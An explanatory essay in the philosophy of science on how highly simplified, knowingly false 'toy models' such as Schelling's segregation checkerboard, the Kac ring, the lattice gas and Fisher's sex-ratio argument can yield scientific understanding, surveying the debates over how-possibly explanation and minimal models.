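# Toy models in science: how highly simplified models yield understanding

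## What is a toy model, and why is it puzzling that a false model teaches us anything?

Scientists often learn about one thing, the target, by studying a model that stands in for it, such as a set of equations that stands in for the climate. A toy model is so simple that an expert can hold all of it in mind, and the people who use it know that it is false of its target. Physicists use the Ising model, a lattice of tiny magnets that each point up or down, to study how materials become magnetic. Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of a predator and its prey. Social scientists use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of agent move around a checkerboard. Scientists do not mean "toy" as an insult, and they commonly say that such models help them understand the world. Philosophers of science have tried to explain how false models could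 do this.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, define a toy model by three features. It is strongly idealized, meaning it rests on assumptions that are literally false of the system it represents. It is extremely simple, containing only a few of the causes or other explanatory factors behind the phenomenon. And it is about a phenomenon, such as segregation in cities, unlike a model of data, such as a smooth curve drawn through an astronomer's observations.

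Simplicity and idealization both come in degrees, and a model can have a lot of one and little of the other. A model of a steel ball falling from a table that includes only gravity is simple and very nearly true. A simulated economy with thousands of goods and perfectly rational traders would be complex and far from true. Toy models are both extremely simple and extremely idealized. The term "toy model" is vague because there is no sharp cutoff for either, but it has clear cases.

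### Two ways of being false

Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds of idealization. Aristotelian idealization leaves something out, as when an astronomer calculates the Earth's orbit from the Sun's pull alone, ignoring the Moon and the other planets. Galilean idealization distorts something that the model includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model of motion on an ice rink that treats the ice as frictionless, when real ice has a little friction. Many models combine the two. The astronomer who leaves out the Moon will probably also treat the Earth as a perfect sphere.

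Philosophers do not all agree that leaving things out makes a model false. A description of Mars that never mentions its colour is incomplete but still true, and some philosophers reserve the word "abstraction" for omissions like this. But a calculation that sets Jupiter's pull on Mars to zero contains a falsehood, because Jupiter does pull on Mars. The omissions that make toy models puzzling are of this second kind, in which the modeller treats a cause as absent when it is present.

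### Schelling's model of segregation

The economist Schelling wanted to know how much segregation individual choices could produce without anyone organizing it. The model he built to find out is the standard example of a toy model in the philosophical literature, and anyone can run it by hand.

1. Take a board divided into squares. Each square holds one agent or stands empty, and an agent's neighbours are the agents on the squares that touch its own, up to eight of them.
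2. Take two kinds of agent, say blue and orange, in roughly equal numbers.
3. Scatter them over the board at random, leaving a good share of the squares empty so that there is room to move.
4. Pick an agent and count its neighbours. If fewer than about 30% of them share its colour, move it to a nearby empty square where it has enough neighbours of its own colour. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Repeat until nobody wants to move.

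A blue agent with eight neighbours needs at least three blue ones to stay where it is, since 30% of eight is 2.4. If it has exactly three, it stays, even though its five orange neighbours outnumber them. Suppose one of those three then moves away because too few of its own neighbours are blue, leaving an empty square. The first agent now has two blue neighbours out of seven, just under 29%, so it moves too. Its departure lowers the blue share for any blue agents it leaves behind, and its arrival elsewhere raises the blue share there. Each move can set off others, and the moves tend to bring like agents together.

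The board ends up in blocks of blue and blocks of orange. In *Segregation*, a version of the model for the widely used simulation program NetLogo, agents start with an average of about 50% of their neighbours in their own colour. When each agent wants at least 30%, the average rises to about 70%, although no agent requires a share that high. Alternating the colours like the squares of a chessboard would also satisfy everyone, because every agent away from the edge would have four like neighbours out of eight. But agents who move one at a time from a random start do not reach that pattern.

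The original experiments used slightly different rules. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) used a board of 13 rows and 16 columns with 138 agents, which he moved by hand. In one run, each agent wanted at least half its neighbours to be of its own colour. At the start, 43 agents were discontented and 13 had no neighbours of the other colour. By the end, 54 had none. The table compares the outcomes for different demands.

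| What each agent wants | Average share of like neighbours at the end | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About a third (one of up to four neighbours, two of five or more) | Under 60% | Schelling |
| At least 30% | About 70% | NetLogo |
| Three like agents on the eight surrounding squares, whoever is on the rest | Just over 75% | Schelling |
| At least half | 80% to 83% | Schelling |

The first two rows look inconsistent because a demand for a third produces less segregation than a demand for 30%. This is partly due to rounding. Under the rule in the first row, an agent with eight neighbours is content with two of its own colour, while under the 30% rule it needs three. Other differences between the two versions may also contribute, such as the NetLogo board having no edges. The rounding matters because people often summarize the model by saying that mild preferences produce strong segregation. Schelling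 called the segregation slight when agents demanded about a third and striking when they demanded half, with a steep rise in between. How mild a preference can be and still divide the board depends on exactly how the modeller writes the rule.

As a description of a real city, the model is false in almost every respect. Its agents know the colour of all their neighbours, can move whenever they like, and start out randomly scattered, which the inhabitants of Chicago or Detroit never were. The model's Aristotelian omissions are at least as serious as these Galilean distortions, and Schelling listed the main ones himself: organized discrimination, whether legal or illegal, and the sorting of rich from poor, which would separate black and white Americans to some extent even if nobody paid attention to colour. He did not claim that individual choice mattered more than either of these, and allowed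 that his subject might rank third in importance on grounds of civil rights and social equity.

### The puzzle

Suppose, then, that someone offers the model as an explanation of segregation in Chicago. There is a short argument that it cannot be one.

1. Whatever explains a phenomenon must be true, or at least approximately true.
2. The assumptions of a toy model are neither.
3. So toy models do not explain.

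The first premise, known as the veridicality condition, is supported by common sense. If an engineer says that a bridge fell because of an explosion, and there was no explosion, the engineer has not explained the fall, even if the story fits the wreckage. Reutlinger and colleagues point out that the condition also appears in theories of explanation that agree on little else. Carl Hempel, who thought that explaining an event meant deriving it from laws of nature and initial conditions, required both the laws and the conditions to be true. Philosophers who think that we explain an event by citing its causes require those causes to be real.

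The second premise is more secure for some toy models than for others. An orbit calculated from the Sun and the Earth alone is close to the real one, and astronomers can use Newtonian mechanics to add the missing planets and improve the answer. That model can fairly be called "approximately true", but the term does not fit a model in which families are scattered at random across Chicago, and modellers have no well-confirmed theory of cities they could use to correct the error.

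Most toy models are too crude to predict quantities precisely, so it is hard to defend them by their predictions. Saying that they give understanding does not obviously help either. On an influential view that the philosopher Michael Strevens holds, understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it, so a model that explains nothing gives no understanding. Others, including Catherine Elgin and Peter Lipton, think a model can give understanding without explaining. Anyone who rejects their view and accepts the argument that toy models do not explain must face the sceptical question that Reutlinger and colleagues raise, whether toy models are anything more than "mathematized science fiction".

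### Ways out

Many philosophers have tried to keep the veridicality condition by looking for truth in the parts of the model that seem false. Strevens, for example, reads an idealized assumption as a true report that some factor makes no difference to the outcome. On this approach, the model is inaccurate only about things that don't matter. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, objects that this requires a modeller to be able to separate what the accurate parts contribute from what the inaccurate parts contribute, and that the assumptions behind such a separation do not typically hold.

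A more modest reply is that the model offers a how-possibly explanation rather than a how-actually one. A how-actually explanation cites the factors that in fact produce a phenomenon, while a how-possibly explanation cites factors that could produce it, whether or not they do. Only how-actually explanations must fully meet the veridicality condition. Read this way, Schelling's model supports the claim that a divided city could arise among people who would be content in a mixed one. That claim can be true even if no actual city became divided in this way.

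The phenomenon may be real in both cases, since Chicago is segregated whichever explanation one gives. The explanations differ in whether they identify possible causes or actual ones. A resemblance between the pattern on the board and a map of the city doesn't show that the model's causes actually produced the city's segregation. Schelling warned that one can seldom infer people's motives from the overall pattern they produce, because quite different motives can lead to the same pattern, and this applies to his own model too. Showing that neighbour preferences did divide a particular city would take evidence from that city about who moved, when and why.

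Others reject the idea that a model has to resemble its target to explain it. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some models explain because the details on which they differ from their targets don't affect the behaviour in question. If they are right, listing a toy model's false assumptions, as I just did for Schelling's, is no objection to it. Nancy Cartwright had already gone further and questioned whether truth has much to do with explanation.

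Finally, one can accept the conclusion and deny that the model explains. The statistician Cosma Shalizi does this in an online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012). Shalizi calls the model extremely beautiful and thinks it has profound things to teach about how individual actions can add up to a result that nobody wants, but holds that it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation arose in the United States. This view is close to the how-possibly reading, which doesn't treat the model as an account of American history either.

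### Two meanings of "minimal model"

Many writers in this debate use the term "minimal model", but they mean two different things by it. For Strevens, and for Weisberg in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, a minimal model contains only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon, and what it includes is accurate. For Batterman and the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, it is a caricature that has the right large-scale behaviour but need not accurately represent the causes in any particular system.

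The two meanings go with different replies to the puzzle, so what a defender of toy models has to prove depends on which one is meant. If Schelling's model is minimal in Weisberg's sense, preferences about neighbours were the cause that mattered in the city under study, and income and organized discrimination made no difference there. Historical evidence about that one city could settle this claim. If the model is minimal in Batterman's sense, cities with different housing markets, laws and residents' habits would all show the same broad pattern. Defending that claim requires a demonstration, across many different systems, that such details don't affect the pattern.

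## When does a toy model show how things are, and when only how they could be?

Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed general theory, and autonomous if it is not. They argue that embedded toy models can give how-actually explanations, while some autonomous ones give only how-possibly explanations. An orbit calculated from the Sun and the Earth alone is an embedded model, and astronomers can correct it because Newtonian mechanics lets them add the missing planets. Schelling's checkerboard is autonomous, and nobody has a theory that would let them correct it in the same way.

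### Explaining and grasping

Their account of understanding adapts Strevens's. A scientist understands a phenomenon through a model if the model explains the phenomenon and the scientist grasps the model. Their "refined simple view" adds that there are two kinds of understanding. Grasping a how-actually explanation gives a scientist how-actually understanding, and grasping a how-possibly explanation gives how-possibly understanding. Both are relative to a discipline, since a model that gives an ecologist understanding may give a physicist none.

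Strevens leaves "grasping" undefined. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks offer a test for something close to it. Scientists find a theory intelligible, they say, if they can see its characteristic qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who finds the kinetic theory of gases intelligible can see that heating a gas in a closed container makes its molecules move faster on average, and so raises its temperature. Reutlinger and colleagues accept this as one form that grasping may take, and leave it to cognitive science to identify others, such as picturing how the system behaves. Grasping alone is not enough, because, as de Regt and Dieks point out, astrology is intelligible too and gives no scientific understanding.

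On this account, simplicity is valuable because researchers need to be able to grasp a model. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of unemployment among people in their early twenties in the Stockholm area from 1993 to 1997. Its 87,924 agents had ages, marital statuses and work histories taken from demographic data, and their chances of finding work depended partly on how many of their neighbours were unemployed. The model is far more realistic than Schelling's, but Reutlinger and colleagues think it is too complex for researchers to grasp and so fails a necessary condition for understanding. This verdict looks hasty by de Regt and Dieks's test, because a sociologist who could not follow 87,924 agents might still foresee that unemployment would cluster in certain neighbourhoods.

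### What a theory adds

A model of the Sun and one planet predicts that the planet's orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newtonian mechanics also lets astronomers estimate the forces the model leaves out. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and is always at least about four times as far from the Earth as the Sun is. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so Jupiter's pull on the Earth is at most about one sixteen-thousandth of the Sun's. Astronomers therefore know that the ellipse is nearly right before they add Jupiter to the model.

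A toy model embedded in a theory does not necessarily give a how-actually explanation. Reutlinger and colleagues also require the theory to justify the model's idealizations in a way that respects the veridicality condition. They are confident that the Ising model of magnetism meets this requirement. They think the biologist Ronald Fisher's model of why many species have about as many males as females may meet it too, with Darwinian evolution as the theory that justifies its idealizations.

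Some models fall in between. Physicists have a well-confirmed theory of quarks, quantum chromodynamics, but at low energies they can solve it only with large computer simulations. The MIT bag model replaces the theory with a simple picture in which quarks move freely inside a hard sphere they cannot leave. The theory inspired this picture, but it is not a model of the theory in the way that the Sun and one planet are a model of Newtonian mechanics. Reutlinger and colleagues class the bag model as autonomous and leave open what kind of understanding it gives.

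### An economy of random exchanges

Their other main example of an autonomous toy model comes from two physicists, Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko, who in 2000 modelled people exchanging money on the pattern of gas molecules colliding. The agents have a single property, an amount of money, which cannot fall below zero and which Reutlinger and colleagues treat as income. They have no preferences, expectations or intelligence. Two agents, picked at random, pool all their money. A random share of the pool goes to one of them and the rest to the other. If the agents start with *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ε is a random number between 0 and 1, the first agent's money changes by

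Δ*m* = ε(*m*₁ + *m*₂) − *m*₁

and the second agent's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose the first agent has 30, the second has 70, and ε comes out at 0.2. The pool is 100, so the first agent leaves with 20 and the second with 80. No trade creates or destroys money, so the total stays the same for the pair and for the whole population.

After many trades, the amounts settle into an exponential distribution, in which each equal step up in income cuts the number of agents above that level by the same factor. If the average is 50, about 37% of agents have more than 50, 14% have more than 100 and 5% have more than 150. Talent and effort cannot explain this inequality, because the model includes neither. Reutlinger and colleagues describe incomes in many real economies as exponential with a "power-law tail", which means that very high incomes are more common than in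 an exponential distribution. They say the model captures this pattern, but the rule as they state it leads to a plain exponential distribution without such a tail.

A later version, the CCM model, lets agents save some of their money and trade with the rest. If both agents in the example save half, they put 15 and 35 into the pool. With a share of 0.2, the first agent gets 10 of the 50 and adds it to the 15 saved, so the two end with 25 and 75. According to Reutlinger and colleagues, the CCM model fits income data more accurately.

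The model uses mathematics from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. That theory is well confirmed for gases, but nobody has confirmed it for economies, so its success with gases does not justify the model's assumptions about people.

### Three defences of idealization

Philosophers have proposed several ways to reconcile idealized models with the veridicality condition. Reutlinger and colleagues try three of them on Schelling's model and the income model.

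Ernan McMullin treated an idealization as a simplification that makes the mathematics manageable and that scientists can later remove. They can remove it for the orbit, where the theory guides the correction, but an autonomous model has no theory to guide them. Its users can still adjust it to fit the data, as they did by adding saving, but a better fit is their only evidence that the adjustment was right. Adjusted models also tend to grow until they are no longer toy models, as Hedström's did.

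Strevens reads idealizations as reports that some factor is irrelevant, and his standard example is the ideal gas. Textbook derivations of the gas law often assume that molecules never collide. They collide all the time, but the collisions make no difference to the law, and on Strevens's reading the false assumption conveys that truth. The income model does not fit this reading, because letting agents save, rather than stake all their money on every trade, changed the results. For Schelling's model to fit, income and education must have made no difference to segregation, and it must not matter if people knew less about who lives around them. Reutlinger and colleagues object that nobody may simply assume this.

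The third defence, dispositionalism, comes from Cartwright and Andreas Hüttemann. On this view, an idealized model truly describes what a system is disposed to do when nothing interferes. A feather is disposed to fall as fast as a stone, and would do so in a vacuum. To work out how it falls in air, a physicist combines gravity with air resistance, using known laws for adding forces. A dispositionalist can likewise say that Schelling's model is true of cities in which income and discrimination play no part. But social scientists want to explain cities in which they do play a part, and have no law for combining the effect of neighbour preferences with the effects of poverty and discrimination.

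Reutlinger and colleagues claim only that some autonomous toy models do not give how-actually understanding, and they expressly decline to say this of all of them. They also admit that they have not ruled out an improved version of one of these defences succeeding. They treat Schelling's model as an explanation only of how segregation is possible, because neither the model nor the available evidence settles whether it identifies the real causes.

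### What how-possibly understanding is good for

De Regt and Dieks dismiss how-possibly understanding as "mere intelligibility". Reutlinger and colleagues defend it as useful, especially for answering questions about what is possible or necessary. Schelling's model, for example, describes a possible case in which segregation arises without racist attitudes. That one case is enough to refute someone who believes that segregation always results from racist attitudes and so could not arise without them.

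A how-possibly model can also be a starting point for a more accurate one. Researchers arrived at the more accurate version of the income model, which includes saving, by asking which of the original's assumptions was most obviously wrong. Teachers also use toy models, because students can quickly learn to calculate with them. A student who practises on the Sun and one planet learns to use Newtonian mechanics and can go on to harder problems within the same theory. Schelling's model isn't part of a larger theory, but a student who practises on it learns to use a model that helps in exploring possibilities and building better models.

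### Could Schelling's model explain more than this?

One way to defend a stronger reading is to show that the result is robust, meaning that it survives changes in the model's assumptions. In *Segregation That No One Seeks* (2012), Ryan Muldoon, Tony Smith and Michael Weisberg found that agents can end up segregated even when they would rather be in the minority, as long as they care about the make-up of a wide enough area. If segregation occurs whatever the details, the details may be irrelevant, as Strevens's defence requires. Reutlinger and colleagues call this strategy promising.

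Testing the robustness of Schelling's model by changing the agents' preferences has two weaknesses. First, it can show whether those preferences matter, but not whether landlords and banks do, because every version of the model leaves them out. Second, a robust result undercuts the explanation it was meant to support. If the board divides both when agents want a few neighbours like themselves and when they would rather be outnumbered, then a divided city is poor evidence that its residents had the mild preferences Schelling described.

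James Nguyen (2020) replies, more radically, that toy models are not false. In *Mirrors Without Warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen present the background to this view as a conflict among three claims: science must be true to be acceptable, scientific claims must be taken literally, and much acceptable science is literally false. Elgin gives up the first claim, while Frigg and Nguyen keep it and give up the second. A road map that prints motorways in blue is accurate because its users know that the colour stands for a type of road. In the same way, they argue, a model can be accurate if its users interpret it properly.

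Nguyen applies this to Schelling's model, in which agents with weak preferences about their neighbours almost always end up segregated. Properly interpreted, the model supports the claim that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour is susceptible to segregation, not that such a city will almost always end up segregated. This claim is less precise than the model's result, but it applies to far more places and can be true even of a city where other forces are stronger. Nguyen thinks that toy models in general trade precision for generality, and finds it plausible that they give how-actually explanations.

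How much segregation a given demand produces in Schelling's checkerboard model depends on details such as rounding, so the model supports a vague claim about susceptibility better than it supports a number. But a true claim about susceptibility may still fail to explain what happened. A house with bad wiring is susceptible to fire, yet if lightning burned it down, the wiring does not explain the fire. There is evidence that American segregation resembles the lightning case. The geographer William Clark (1992) found that groups in one metropolitan area were unwilling to choose neighbourhoods without a large proportion of their own race, a much stronger preference than the one in the model. Other researchers attribute segregation mainly to discrimination in housing. If the cities would have been segregated even without mild preferences, those preferences do not explain their segregation.

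So Nguyen can be right that the model is accurate while Reutlinger and colleagues are right that it explains only how segregation could arise. But their reasoning needs a correction, because they connect how-possibly explanation with failure to meet the veridicality condition. On Nguyen's reading, the model's claim about cities is true, but it lacks evidence that the susceptibility helped cause segregation in the cities where it occurred.

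### Toy models without targets

All these views assume that a toy model represents something. Luczak (2017), in *Talk about toy models*, argues that toy models can serve important scientific purposes without representing anything. His main example is the Kac ring, which the mathematician Mark Kac introduced in the 1950s to study a puzzle about heat and gases. The laws that govern individual molecules work equally well forwards and backwards in time, yet we never see mixed gases separate. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had tried to derive this one-way behaviour from those laws, and his critics argued that no such derivation could work.

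The ring is a circle of sites, some of them marked, and each site holds a black or a white ball. At every step all the balls move one place round, and a ball that leaves a marked site changes colour. Suppose the ring has 1,000 sites, 100 of them marked at random, and all the balls start white. If a tenth of the balls of each colour sit on marked sites at every step, the surplus of white over black shrinks by a fifth each time. About 55% of the balls are then white after ten steps, and the mixture keeps getting closer to even. Yet reversing the motion restores the starting position. Even without a reversal, after 2,000 steps every ball has left every marked site exactly twice, so all the balls are white again.

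The ring therefore has rules that work in both directions, but its behaviour looks one-way for a long time. It also shows that the smooth approach to a mixture follows from the assumption that a ball's colour is unrelated to whether its site is marked. That assumption cannot hold forever, since the white balls eventually come back. The ring shows that two-way rules can produce such behaviour just by being an example, whether or not its balls resemble molecules.

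Luczak and Lena Zuchowski have found the same use of toy models in earlier work by the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, according to SMU, the Singapore university that hosts Luczak's work. The Ehrenfests used a simple model of balls in urns mainly as a counterexample to one objection to Boltzmann. In *Toys as tools for good science*, Luczak (2023) develops the contrast between toy and representational models and connects it with what their users intend.

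The disagreement is partly about the definition of a toy model and partly about what certain models are for. Reutlinger and colleagues define toy models as models of a phenomenon, so a ring that represented nothing would not count as one. Luczak's account fits best when the question is whether an argument holds, such as the argument that reversible rules cannot produce seemingly irreversible behaviour. It also fits Schelling's model when the model is used only to refute the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice, but not when it is also used to make claims about a real city such as Chicago.

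### Learning from a model with no known link to the world

Till Grüne-Yanoff and Roberto Fumagalli have disagreed for a decade about how much a model with no established connection to anything real can teach scientists about the world. They call such models "minimal", using the term in a third sense, stricter than Weisberg's or Batterman's. A minimal model in their sense does not resemble the world, need not obey natural laws and does not isolate any real cause.

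Grüne-Yanoff argues that scientists can learn from minimal models, because a model that presents a credible possibility can change how confident they should be that something is necessary or impossible. In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, he distinguishes five kinds of opportunity to learn from models of merely possible processes, with examples from economics, biology, psychology and sociology. Much like Reutlinger and colleagues, he holds that Schelling's model mattered because it contradicted the belief that segregation must come from racist preferences.

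Fumagalli (2015), in *No Learning from Minimal Models*, replies that defenders of this view have not said which features of a minimal model scientists learn from. He argues that scientists learn nothing about a real target from such a model unless they add information or assumptions about the target. Both sides accept that agents on a board can separate, but they disagree about whether this shows that the same could happen in a city.

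Grüne-Yanoff's answer relies on credibility, an idea he takes from the economist Robert Sugden, who compares a credible model to a realistic novel. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* examines this answer and treats it as a challenge for toy models. The difficulty is that readers can find a novel's plot convincing even when it depends on something that could not happen, such as a poison that no chemist could make. They judge whether the story is coherent by what they already believe, so their judgment is only as reliable as those beliefs.

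Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff (2024) tried to dissolve the dispute by separating two kinds of possibility. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out, and objectively possible if it could really happen, whatever anyone knows. For all a burglar knows, a safe might open on 1234, but if the owner has set another code, it can't. They argue that, with this distinction in place, minimal models can justify claims of objective possibility. Fumagalli, in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, denies this, but allows that highly idealized models, including the kind that Reutlinger and colleagues discuss, may provide knowledge of what is possible. Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, had argued that what scientists know to be true of a model can justify conclusions about what is possible for a target that resembles it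 in the relevant ways.

Fumagalli has the stronger argument about strictly minimal models, since a model with no link to cities gives no reason to believe anything about them. But Schelling's model is not strictly minimal, because people do notice who their neighbours are, some care, and some move. Anyone who concludes from the model that segregation could arise from mild preferences is relying on these facts, even if only implicitly, and the facts are known well enough to support the conclusion.

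Getting from a possible explanation to an actual one would take the same kind of outside support. In *Not-so-minimal Models*, Casini uses two simulations of asset prices to argue that a model can explain a real economic phenomenon even if it isolates no real cause, provided that what holds in the model also holds outside it (external validity). Nobody can check this by running the simulation again, because it depends on how the model relates to actual markets.

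## Can a model explain without resembling what it explains?

Casini's condition still makes a model's value depend on a likeness between the model and the world. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) deny that likeness is what makes certain models explanatory. They argue against what they call common features accounts, which hold that a model explains because it shares the relevant features of its target. These accounts include Strevens's view, which requires a model to get the difference-making causes right, and views that require a model to match the mechanism inside its target or to mirror the target's mathematical structure.

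Batterman and Rice accept that their models have something in common with real systems. Their complaint is that citing the shared features leaves three questions open:

1. Why are these features necessary for the phenomenon?
2. Why are all the other details irrelevant to it?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

In their view, a caricature explains because scientists can answer these questions. They argue for this using a model of flowing liquids and a model of sex ratios.

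### The lattice gas

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, which don't include molecules, to calculate how water and air flow. Fluids with very different molecules obey these equations, and so does a model fluid called the lattice gas, which is simple enough to run by hand on paper, given enough time.

1. Draw a grid on which every point has six neighbours, spaced 60° apart. Put particles on some of the points and give each particle one of the six directions.
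2. Move every particle one step in its direction.
3. Where particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, turn each one's direction by 60°. Let all the others carry on as they were.
4. Repeat many times, then average the number and momentum of the particles over patches of the grid.

Suppose a particle heading east meets another heading west. Their momenta cancel, so both turn by 60° and leave in opposite directions. There are still two particles, and their total momentum is still zero. If two particles meet at an angle, their momenta do not cancel, and they pass straight through each other.

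No water molecule behaves like this, but averaged over thousands of particles and steps, the motion is very much like that of a real fluid. In 1989 the physicist Leo Kadanoff and two colleagues compared simulations of flow through a pipe with theory. The lattice gas reproduced the parabolic profile of smooth flow, in which the fluid is still at the walls and fastest in the middle. If *y* is the distance from one wall as a fraction of the pipe's width, the speed is 4*y*(1 − *y*) times the top speed, so a quarter of the way across, the fluid moves at 75% of its top speed.

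Batterman and Rice list three features that the lattice gas shares with real fluids. Particles affect only their neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and no direction is special (symmetry).

Physicists learned how much symmetry matters when a simpler model failed. Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau had built a lattice gas on a square grid, where particles can move in only four directions. Its rules are local and obey conservation laws, but its large-scale flow depends on direction relative to the grid. In 1986 Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau found that a square grid lacks the symmetry needed to reproduce the Navier–Stokes equations and that a grid with six directions has enough. *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* (Boghosian 1999) presents their model as the discovery that earlier attempts had been leading to.

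The momentum carried by a flow depends partly on a sum over the directions a particle can take. Each direction contributes the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between it and the flow. On the square grid, the sum is 2 when the fluid flows along a grid line and 1 when it flows diagonally. On the six-direction grid, the sum is 2.25 whichever way the fluid flows.

This finding mostly helps common features accounts. A model that lacks one of the shared features does not flow like water, so the explanation depends partly on the likeness. Batterman and Rice can fairly reply that they never called the shared features optional, and that the six-direction grid is less symmetric than water, since turning it by 30° changes it. Physicists needed a calculation to learn that six directions are enough once the motion has been averaged. Boghosian and colleagues (2001) explain that, with sufficient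 symmetry, one can show that the particles' density and velocity satisfy the Navier–Stokes equations at large scales.

### Renormalization with coins and dice

Batterman and Rice use renormalization to explain why other details are irrelevant. In renormalization, physicists repeatedly average out small-scale detail and rescale what is left. A small example from probability illustrates the idea.

A fair coin toss scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails is a random quantity with an average of zero. Adding two independent copies of such a quantity and dividing by the square root of 2 gives a new quantity, and the same step can be repeated on the result. Each addition blurs the details of the distribution. The sum has twice the variance of one copy, so dividing by the square root of 2 restores the original spread.

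After one round, the coin's possible scores are −1.41, 0 and 1.41, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The two spikes have started to turn into a hump. Excess kurtosis tracks this change. It is the average fourth power of the score divided by the square of the variance, minus 3, and it is zero for the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For the coin it starts at 1 − 3 = −2. Each round halves it, because adding two copies doubles the gap between the average fourth power and that of a normal curve with the same variance, and dividing by the square root of 2 then cuts that gap to a quarter.

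A die behaves in the same way once we subtract its average of 3.5 and rescale it to the coin's spread. This isn't true of a Cauchy variable, such as the position where a torch's beam lands on a long wall when we point the torch at a random angle. Shallow angles send the spot so far away, so often, that the variance is infinite.

| Rounds | Coin: excess kurtosis | Die: excess kurtosis | Cauchy: width compared with the start |
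|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1.27 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.63 | 1.4 |
| 5 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.7 |
| 10 | −0.002 | −0.001 | 32 |

The central limit theorem, a basic result of probability, guarantees a normal curve here, which a kurtosis near zero would not do by itself. The normal curve is a fixed point of the procedure, because another round leaves it unchanged. All the quantities that end up at the same fixed point form a universality class. The coin and the die belong to the normal curve's class because their variance is finite, regardless of how many faces they have. The Cauchy variable is outside this class, since it keeps its own shape and gets wider with every round.

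Kadanoff's version, which Batterman and Rice describe, divides the Ising model's grid of magnets into blocks of four. It replaces each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the four did, breaking ties at random. It then shrinks the new grid to the old spacing and repeats the process.

Physicists developed this method to explain why some very different materials behave alike near their critical temperatures. As a fluid under pressure approaches its critical temperature, the densities of its liquid and vapour converge. That temperature is 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon, yet near it the difference in density shrinks in the same way for both. The difference is proportional to about the 0.33 power of the relative distance from the critical temperature, so getting eight times closer roughly halves it. Some magnets lose their magnetization, and some alloys lose their internal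 order, with the same exponent.

Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, explains that when particles interact only over short distances, renormalization shows that the exponent depends on essentially two things, the number of dimensions of space and how many numbers it takes to describe the ordering at each point (one for the density of a fluid). The three-dimensional Ising model matches xenon on both, so physicists can use it to calculate xenon's exponent, although it contains no xenon atoms. Batterman and Rice think the lattice gas and water are related in the same way.

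### Sons and daughters

Their other example is Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many offspring as the females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons then have more grandchildren, the tendency spreads, and males become less scarce. If females are scarce, the same thing happens in reverse.

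The argument also covers sons and daughters that cost different amounts to raise. Suppose parents raise *M* sons at a cost of *C*ₘ each and *F* daughters at a cost of *C*_f each, and this generation goes on to have *G* offspring. Each unit of food or effort spent on sons brings *G*/(*M* *C*ₘ) grandchildren, and each unit spent on daughters brings *G*/(*F* *C*_f). Whenever one return is higher, parents who shift their spending towards it do better. The population settles only when the returns are equal, which means that total spending on sons equals total spending on daughters:

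*M* *C*ₘ = *F* *C*_f

so the share of sons is

*M*/(*M* + *F*) = *C*_f/(*C*ₘ + *C*_f)

If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, a third of the offspring are sons. With 100 sons, 200 daughters and 600 grandchildren, each son has six offspring and each daughter three, so both yield three per unit of resources. Batterman and Rice print the formula for the share of sons with the resources for a son in the numerator, and Povich (2016) repeats it in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. If the terms mean what both papers say, that formula gives two thirds, the share of daughters.

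Batterman and Rice treat all populations with equal numbers of males and females as a universality class. In these populations, a son and a daughter take the same parental resources to raise, on average. But nobody has derived this class by renormalization. Rodriguez points out that no comparable mathematics has yet been applied to Fisher's model, and Povich notes that Batterman and Rice never say which method would replace renormalization in biology.

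Fisher's argument can explain without it why mating habits are irrelevant to the sex ratio. Suppose a tenth of the males in some species father all the young. Because every offspring has two parents, the average male still has as many offspring as the average female when their numbers are equal, so this mating habit does not disturb the balance. But this explanation does not support the idea that one mathematical method lies behind both examples.

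### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

*On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (Lange 2015) raises three objections to this account, and *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (McKenna 2021) answers each of them.

Explanation normally runs one way. Physicists may use the lattice gas to explain how water flows, but they never use water to explain the lattice gas. Lange argues that if the model explains water because the two belong to the same universality class, then water should explain the model equally well. McKenna replies that a minimal model explanation shows why many different systems behave alike, not why water in particular behaves as it does. On this view, the demonstration that the systems belong to one class is what explains their shared behavior, so neither the lattice gas nor water has to explain the other. This answers the objection, but it also means that the model explains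 nothing on its own, which McKenna openly accepts.

Lange also suspects that the account is itself a common features account, since water and the lattice gas have in common that they end up at the same fixed point. McKenna answers that common features accounts give a single answer to two questions, how accurate a model must be and what makes it explanatory. Ending up at the same fixed point might help to answer the second, but a modeller cannot learn from it what the model has to get right. The distinction is real, but it saves the account only by narrowing the view it opposes, because a philosopher could say that shared features explain without saying that accuracy alone does.

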